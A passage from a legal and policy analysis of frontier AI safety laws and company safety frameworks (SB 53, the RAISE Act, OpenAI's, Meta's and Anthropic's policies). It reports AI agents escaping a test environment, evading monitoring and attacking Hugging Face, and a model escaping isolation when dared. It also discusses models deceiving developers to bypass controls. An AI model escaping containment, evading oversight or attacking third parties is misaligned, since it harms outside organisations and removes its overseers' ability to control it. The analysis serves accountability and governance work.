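The matter could instead depend on when the test happens. The exemption covers a model only until it goes on the market, so its wording would exclude tests of a model that customers were already using, and tests of an unreleased model would be much more likely to qualify. If the courts read the exemption broadly, Article 55 would not govern containment during many of the riskiest tests, since companies often examine a model's most dangerous abilities before they release it.

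## "Reasonable" and self-written standards in California and New York law

The EU's research exemption may exclude many tests of unreleased models from Article 55. California's frontier AI law has no such exemption, but it lets each company write the rules it must follow. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the law's name for a frontier safety policy.

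The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single cyberattack that seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

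### How a company's qualifiers enter the law

California's Attorney General can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and can reach $1 million per violation.

Suppose one company promises to test hacking agents only on isolated networks, and another promises to do so "where feasible". If both run the same test on a connected network, the first has broken the law, but the second has broken it only if isolation was feasible. SB 53 doesn't define "feasible" or specify who must prove feasibility. A plaintiff normally has to prove a breach, so the Attorney General would probably have to show that isolation was feasible, using evidence mostly held by the company.

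OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains promises with and without a feasibility qualifier. If OpenAI decides that a model needs deeper testing, it will have outsiders evaluate the model's capabilities "when available and feasible". If a model reaches Critical, the highest risk level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The second promise makes no exception for cost or difficulty, but it applies only once OpenAI classifies the model as Critical.

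SB 53 also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. It excuses statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among the bill's amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

The exception covers only statements. A company that honestly and reasonably misreads its own framework can say it has complied without breaking the rule on false statements, but it can still owe a penalty for not complying.

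A company can also weaken its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the justification does not have to meet any standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, has described SB 53's minimum requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", along with communicating honestly about the plan and not violating it.

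In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader warns that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. Because companies have to publish a framework, the ban is more likely to affect how they word it than to keep them silent. A lawyer reviewing a draft has good reason to add "where feasible", since the phrase makes a breach harder to prove and has no downside for the company.

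Employees may make that tactic riskier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that they can now report a company that does not comply with its framework. An engineer on a safety team might know that isolation was feasible, or that nobody had checked whether it was.

### The duty of care that California and New York gave up

California's legislature had passed a bill with a more demanding standard, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), it also had larger penalties and would have required developers to take steps against others misusing their models.

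Under SB 1047, a court could have asked what a careful developer would have done, as in a negligence case, and a company could not have lowered that standard by adding a qualifier to its own policy. In SB 53, the words "reasonable under the circumstances" apply to a company's statements about its safety, not to the safety itself. The law's opening findings mention the need for "due care" but do not impose a duty.

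The older standard also had a drawback, because developers with little settled practice to guide them would have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable. The order against LabMD had the same problem. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Newsom instead objected that the bill covered only the most expensive and largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security". The law he signed a year later also covers only very large models.

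New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature when O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) compared it with SB 53. Both relied on safety protocols that developers write and disclose, but the New York bill also prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have followed its own protocol exactly and still violated that prohibition.

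Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amended text, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban on deployments that create an unreasonable risk and instead requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The strength of the main safety duty will therefore depend, as in California, on what each company writes. New York is still stricter on some points. For example, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

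### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute over a company's own wording came about a month after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

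The missing safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, which means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The dispute turns on two neighbouring columns of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*:

| Column in the row for High cybersecurity | What it contains on misalignment |
|---|---|
| Associated risk of severe harm | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass isolation or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage all other risks |
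| Risk-specific safeguard guidelines | Require safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The safeguards column does not mention it, so the Midas Project reads a High rating for cybersecurity as enough to require the safeguards once OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company.

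OpenAI reads the two columns together, so the safeguards are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to make this meaning more explicit in future versions. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

The heading "risk-specific" supports OpenAI because it links each safeguard to the risk beside it. Another table in the framework, on less developed categories of risk, also supports OpenAI. Its suggested response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model also has a High rating in any main category.

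But that second table also supports the Midas Project's position. If autonomy combined with any High rating already calls for a report on misalignment, the separate entry for cybersecurity adds little unless it applies to models without autonomy. Justice Brennan reasoned the same way in Cotton Dust.

The framework also lists a model's "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests OpenAI should have documented the model's lack of autonomy as a safeguard, instead of using it as a reason to skip the requirement.

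The Midas Project's reading seems better, though the question is closer than some of OpenAI's critics suggest. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary from before the dispute, also said that a High cybersecurity rating triggers the misalignment safeguards, but qualified this with "probably".

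### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed to know how autonomous its model was. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The model's results in simulated attacks on computer networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a test by Irregular, an outside security laboratory.

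OpenAI treated its uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it cited a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it might have had to apply the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

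OpenAI would also have struggled to argue that it had met the requirement. It was monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a report on internal deployment safeguards.

A court would not have to accept OpenAI's account of what it meant. The *Preparedness Framework* gives the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, the final word in some unclear cases, but only on whether the framework covers a model. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and could read a framework the same way. They must also interpret SB 53 itself liberally, in line with its purposes. But a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for following a reasonable reading of its own text, even though the good-faith exception does not cover compliance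 itself.

The Midas Project assumes that the *Preparedness Framework* is the document that SB 53 makes binding, which is another possible weakness in its case. OpenAI has also published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose definition of loss of control closely resembles wording in SB 53. If OpenAI showed that this was its official framework under the law, the Attorney General would have to find the promise in that document or show that it incorporated the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI did not make this argument when it answered the accusation in February, but said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

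The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. No penalty or ruling over the release is publicly known.

### Was the model in the July attack "Critical"?

The argument about autonomy came up again in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes Johnston as saying that the model responsible "clearly has long-range autonomy". The attack involved newer models, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February, but it made OpenAI's February argument much harder to apply to the newer models.

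Several AI safety experts went further and argued that the models had reached Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Johnston thought the framework's language left room for dispute, because the flaws the agents exploited might not have been severe enough. That doubt affects only the first alternative, but under the second, OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was new or the targets were well defended. The company did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models were Critical. It said it was conducting a review and would publish a technical report.

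OpenAI had promised to halt development of Critical systems until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, that promise allows development to resume once the safeguards are specified, even if they are not yet in place. A separate passage fills the gap by requiring Critical systems to have sufficient safeguards during development.

In August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. It also began preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). SB 53 would let OpenAI set different thresholds in a new version, as long as it explained any material change.

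### The view that SB 53 did not cover the attack

KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the law's rules on both disclosure and enforcement.

Developers must report only a "critical safety incident", and most kinds require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the July attack. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

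A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, counts as an incident even if no harm results. The definition leaves out evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, but the exclusion is narrower. OpenAI designed the test to measure how well models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. If the agents did deceive the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, OpenAI might have had to report the incident.

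The duty to comply with a framework applies even if there is nothing to report. If OpenAI's framework required a safeguard that the company left out of the test, the Attorney General could seek a penalty even though nobody was hurt. The law may therefore have covered OpenAI's conduct before the attack even if it did not cover the attack itself.

In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law OpenAI had not supported until Newsom signed it. The amendments would extend the law to frontier models during training and evaluation, and would require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout model development.

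These amendments to SB 53 would put the duty to monitor in the law instead of leaving it to a company's framework. A developer could not weaken that duty by adding "where feasible" to its own policy, although legislators could put the same words in the statute. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also protect OpenAI's lead by creating an obstacle for competitors. OpenAI made the request with only days left in California's legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

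### California's lawsuit over the attack

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares and lets a court order anyone interfering with them to stop.

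The Attorney General alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its experimental models behaved unpredictably, removed protections that its public models have, and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. The company has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

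An attack can be foreseeable even if it is "unprecedented", which is how OpenAI described this one, as Boone (2026) noted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In April 2025, the *Preparedness Framework* had described models that could bypass isolation and monitoring, in the same table row that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. In April 2026, according to KQED, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos had escaped from an isolated system after a researcher dared it to try.

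OpenAI could reply that it foresaw the general danger but not that this test would lead to an attack on another company. The alleged warning signs are therefore the more damaging part of the case. Either OpenAI saw them and carried on, knowing that this environment was failing, or it missed them, which gives the state a stronger argument that its monitoring was inadequate.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an internal policy can show that a company's public account of its safeguards was misleading, or that its own staff considered a precaution necessary, though it is not in itself an unfair business practice. It also weakens any claim that the precaution was infeasible, since companies do not usually adopt rules they believe they cannot follow.

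OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Similar failures at other companies might persuade a judge that containment is difficult, but they would not excuse OpenAI if a careful company would have done more. The court rejected a similar defense from tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. If every lab had identified the problem before July, that also supports the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable.

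Neither law contains the word "feasible", but OpenAI could probably still cite the difficulty and cost of better containment in its defense. California courts ask whether a public nuisance is unreasonable, which involves comparing the harm with the social value of the conduct. Many of them also decide whether a business practice is unfair by weighing its harm against the defendant's reasons for it. OpenAI could argue that making its models safe requires testing their dangerous abilities, and that stricter isolation would have slowed this work.

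OpenAI's later actions may weaken that argument. In August, the company reported that it was raising security standards in its research environments, at "great cost" and with delays to its research. California plaintiffs generally cannot use later improvements to prove negligence, but courts may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. OSHA used SeaWorld's later changes in the same way. OpenAI may therefore do better to argue that the precautions would have seemed too expensive before July than that they were impossible.

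The state is asking the court to end the practices and to make the defendants return improperly obtained money and surrender any profits from the practices. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order specifying how it must contain its agents could matter far more than the penalties.

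### When a safety promise becomes deception

The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI meant to lie. This is stricter than SB 53, which excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. SB 53 also preserves duties and remedies under existing law, so a statement it excuses could probably still violate the Unfair Competition Law.

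A vague statement of good intentions usually can't support a deception claim. In 2017 a federal appeals court considered a lawsuit by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had violated the company's published ethics code. The court held that the code was "inherently aspirational" and that publishing it did not amount to a claim that everyone at the company obeyed it.

By contrast, California's false advertising laws can apply to factual claims about how a company operates. The activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that these statements were commercial speech, so those laws could apply to them. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

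"We take safety seriously" is close to Hewlett-Packard's code, because no evidence could show exactly when it became false. An engineer can check the claim "Our test network has no connection to the internet", so it is closer to Nike's statements. A promise about the future, such as "we will isolate every dangerous test", can be deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, or kept advertising it after abandoning the practice. In California, a company would also struggle to call its frontier AI framework aspirational, because SB 53 requires the company to comply with it.

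According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and "with constant oversight", and described its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure. "Robust" and "secure" leave OpenAI some room to argue, but "constant oversight" is easier to disprove if hundreds of agents attacked another company for more than two days without OpenAI noticing.

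OpenAI can point out that it disclosed some of these limits. In February, the GPT-5.3-Codex system card acknowledged that the company's internal monitoring did not prevent harm. But that disclosure concerned one kind of internal use, and few customers read system cards. A judge might decide that a caveat in a technical report did not correct a broader assurance to the public.

The number of incidents raises a similar problem. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. Disclosing some incidents can mislead people if it implies that there were no others, but whether it did here would depend largely on how OpenAI described its list and how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

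A feasibility qualifier makes a statement harder to prove false, but the statement still makes a claim. A company that promises isolation "where feasible" implies that it will find out whether isolation is feasible. If its records showed that nobody had checked, the promise could be deceptive even if isolation was impossible. The state would need those records to make this argument, but it complains that OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

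## "Commercially practicable" and conditions on competitors in company safety policies

Companies that write their own safety frameworks also decide what excuses them from their commitments. In the largest developers' policies, the most contested exceptions concern money and competitors. Meta promises some protections only if they are "commercially practicable", and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made some safeguards depend on what other developers do.

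### Meta's Critical tier

Meta's April 2026 rewrite kept the phrase "technically feasible and commercially practicable" but changed the promises around it. The 2025 version limited access to a Critical model to a small number of experts, and the qualifier covered only the accompanying security protections. Meta now promises to "initiate protocols for heightened access controls", and the qualifier covers those too.

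In 2025 Meta also promised to "stop development" if a model reached Critical and the company could not mitigate the risk. In the new table, the measure for a Critical model is "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta will continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". A firmer passage after the table allows development to continue only once Meta has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If Meta decided that a risk above moderate was acceptable, it could continue development in line with the table and still violate that passage.

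Other changes made the framework stricter. Under the old text, Meta could resume development once it had "identified" adequate mitigations, whereas the new passage requires it to implement and validate them. To reach Critical, a model previously had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now it qualifies if its continued development could "substantially contribute" to one.

### How a court might read "commercially practicable"

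American contract law has a doctrine called commercial impracticability, and a judge looking for the usual meaning of "commercially practicable" might start there, even though Meta's framework is not a contract. The doctrine excuses a party when an unexpected event makes a contract far more burdensome than both sides had assumed. Under the official commentary to the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods in nearly every state, higher cost alone is no excuse unless an unforeseen event has changed the essential nature of the performance.

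In *Transatlantic Financing v. United States* (1966), a ship was carrying wheat from Texas to Iran when Egypt closed the Suez Canal. The detour around Africa added about $44,000 to a voyage priced at about $306,000. Judge Wright of the D.C. Circuit held that this 14% increase did not make the voyage impracticable. The California Supreme Court did excuse a builder in *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* (1916). The builder had promised to take all the gravel for a bridge from one landowner, but the remaining gravel was under water and would have cost ten to twelve times the usual amount to extract.

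If a judge applied that standard to Meta, the company would have to provide protections even if they cost much more than it had hoped to spend, and would be excused only from those with an extreme cost. Meta could hardly call a security programme costing $1 billion a year impracticable, since that is about 0.5% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

The comparison is imperfect because the impracticability doctrine excuses a party that made an absolute promise and then met an unforeseen event. Attempts to steal a Critical model are foreseeable, since Meta made the promise to guard against them. But Meta does not need the doctrine, because it wrote its own limit into the text, and a judge might read that limit more generously. The burden of proof could also differ, because a party that claims impracticability must prove it, whereas California's Attorney General would probably have to prove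 that better protection had been practicable.

Contracts that require "commercially reasonable efforts" are a closer match, because the parties to them also write the limit themselves. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), a dispute over a failed merger, the Delaware Supreme Court read such a clause as a duty to take all reasonable steps. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a brewer bought the Ballantine beer brand, promised its "best efforts" to sell the beer, and then sharply cut the advertising. A federal appeals court held that the brewer did not have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, but could not simply put its own profit first.

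Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project objected to Meta's phrase soon after it appeared. He argued that it commits Meta to protections only when they suit its interests, which is how a company decides everything anyway, and that with the same disclaimer Meta could safely promise a million dollars to anyone who asked. He is right as long as Meta alone decides what is practicable. The contract cases suggest that an independent judge would demand more than convenience, but a judge will consider the question only if somebody can bring a case. That person would also have to show that Meta had classified the model as Critical.

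The word "commercially" could also cover delay. Meta could argue that a protection that costs little to install is impracticable because it would delay a model's release by six months. The framework does not rule this out, so a clause about cost could also excuse Meta from protections that would put it behind competitors.

### Google and OpenAI on their rivals

In a February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google said that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It said that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, so it presented those safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The passage does not require Google to announce a decision not to adopt the protocols, or to keep any minimum level of protection.

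*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a narrower clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

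The public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of these conditions. A company can rely on an ordinary feasibility qualifier without telling anyone, but OpenAI would have to admit publicly that it was adjusting its requirements. The clause also applies only after a competitor has released a system, so OpenAI cannot invoke it merely because it fears what a competitor is building.

The condition on overall risk gets weaker as rivals become more reckless. If a rival releases a model that helps with biological weapons and has no safeguards, anyone who wants that help can already get it, so OpenAI could remove most of its own protections and argue that it had hardly changed the total risk. OpenAI would still have to keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival, but it could do so by being only slightly better than the least careful company in the industry.

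### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, went further than any of these. The company committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the passage in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), from an old online discussion in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear".

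The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it widened. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, required only that a competitor had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it might then lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the risk would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

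On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise to pause. The company kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which it had found affordable, but moved many of its more demanding plans into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

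This resembles a change in the burden of proof. The second version let Anthropic do less only if it had evidence about a careless competitor. Under the third, the company must do more only if someone inside it has evidence about careful competitors or about Anthropic's lead. If nobody knows what rivals are doing, the second version required the stronger safeguards and the third does not.

### What version 3.4 promises

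The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It sets out the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry. The two differ most for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that its own employees could not do so, "up to and including the company's CEO".

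Anthropic's own plan for the same models is to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It also plans to find more weaknesses in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. These steps are useful, but unlike the recommendations, most of them specify work to do rather than results to achieve, so Anthropic could complete every research project and still have weights that a state could steal.

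The plan draws on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable". The goals are not hard commitments, but the company says it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to reach it. By April, Anthropic had met two goals by launching the moonshot projects and finishing an internal report on how changes in data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the work. That was sensible, since starting a research project is much easier than making it succeed.

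Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it decides to proceed partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that reasoning is a major factor, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

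Appendix A contains the firmest promises about competitors:

| Scenario | What Anthropic must first believe | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
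| All competitors are careful | Strong evidence shows that everyone who has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

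These promises do not cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies have highly capable models and all but one are careful. Anthropic would not be clearly ahead, and not every competitor would be careful, so neither promise to delay would apply. One careless company could release Anthropic from the duty to match all the others. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in such cases, but the decision would be its own.

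The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the overall pace of progress. If AI tools were doing much of the research but progress stayed steady because other sources of improvement had slowed, the model would not meet that test. The promises to delay could therefore remain inactive while AI did a large share of the company's work.

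The promise about a competitor's better safeguard has no such threshold, and its feasibility qualifier is more precise than Meta's. Anthropic must act if it could match the safeguard at comparable cost, so the competitor's experience is evidence of what is affordable. But Anthropic only has to make an effort, and it may know little about a competitor's costs.

### The argument from collective action

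Anthropic defends the change with an argument about competition, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer paused to add safeguards, others might continue with weaker ones.
3. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
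4. A pause by one company could therefore make the world less safe.
5. A responsible company should not promise such a pause regardless of what its rivals do.

Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. In February, it also gave a more practical reason. Its models had come close to some danger thresholds without clearly passing them. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that it was high. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but thought such ambiguous evidence would persuade few other companies or governments to act.

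The claim that risk depends on everyone is more convincing for some dangers than for others. A person who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the least protected model, so one company's safeguards do little good if an equally capable rival has none. But a model that escapes from its developer's tests adds to the total risk whatever other developers do. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe in this way. If the accidents are independent, the total chance is about 4.9% per year. If one developer stops and the other four change nothing, it falls to about 3.9%. For accidents, Anthropic's argument works only if its pause would raise the total risk from the other developers by more than that one percentage point.

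A company two years behind the leader would not slow its rivals by pausing, but a pause by the leader would delay the most dangerous models, at least until someone caught up. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was arguably in the lead by the time it dropped the promise, and he objects that it is now willing to reach the thresholds first. The appendix would require Anthropic to delay if it had a clear lead and its model was "highly capable", but a company can seldom be sure how close its competitors are.

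The claim about losing influence is the hardest to test, and every developer can make it. If each of the five companies believes it is the responsible one, all five will continue, and each can cite the other four as its reason. Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real. They argue that if only a rule for everyone can solve it, Anthropic should push harder for one, and they judge that its efforts so far fall short of what its own reasoning requires.

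A foundry cannot use competition as an excuse for not complying with an OSHA standard, because its competitors must comply too. Anthropic's fear of being undercut is more reasonable, since its policy binds no other company. That fear is a reason to want a law, but it does not show that the safeguards are infeasible.

### Whether Anthropic broke its word

The company's defenders say outsiders misread the old policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives a personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He admits that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably.

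This does not fit well with Anthropic's official account that the old policy required acceptable levels of risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That account implies that the company gave up an unconditional promise, whereas Karnofsky's implies that the promise was always conditional and that the rewrite mainly made the condition more prominent and reversed the baseline. The second version of the policy supports Karnofsky, since it contained the clause about competitors. But few readers would have expected the clause to matter as much as it did, because Anthropic had presented it as an exception.

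Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from that impression and should answer for it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights against state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz says people relied on such assurances when deciding whether to support the company. He also expects rivals to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety, now that a company known for caution has endorsed the reasoning behind the race.

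Yet Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, and Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. Their complaint is about accountability for the promise, so showing that the new policy is wiser does not resolve it. Mowshowitz fears that pointing to worse companies will become a "basically universal excuse" for going ahead. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

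Williams and Freund began with a similar reaction but ended up more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate its share of the risk. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more information. They prefer the last, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

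They still see a drawback. Breaking a promise to pause by releasing a model would have caused a scandal and perhaps a government response, and they doubt that a Risk Report admitting high risk would. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Spending on staff would not have left the company far behind, so competition does not explain why that promise is missing.

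### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, its competitor OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that its policy had committed it to do so at the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

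OpenAI did not mention its clause on competitors in the August announcement, although it had an obvious rival in Anthropic. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic had warned that careful developers could fall behind others, yet it kept going while OpenAI slowed down, though it may have been right about its own models. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* relays the view that OpenAI risked being "replaced by Anthropic" if it kept slowing down alone, and that a pause would have to cover the whole industry to last.

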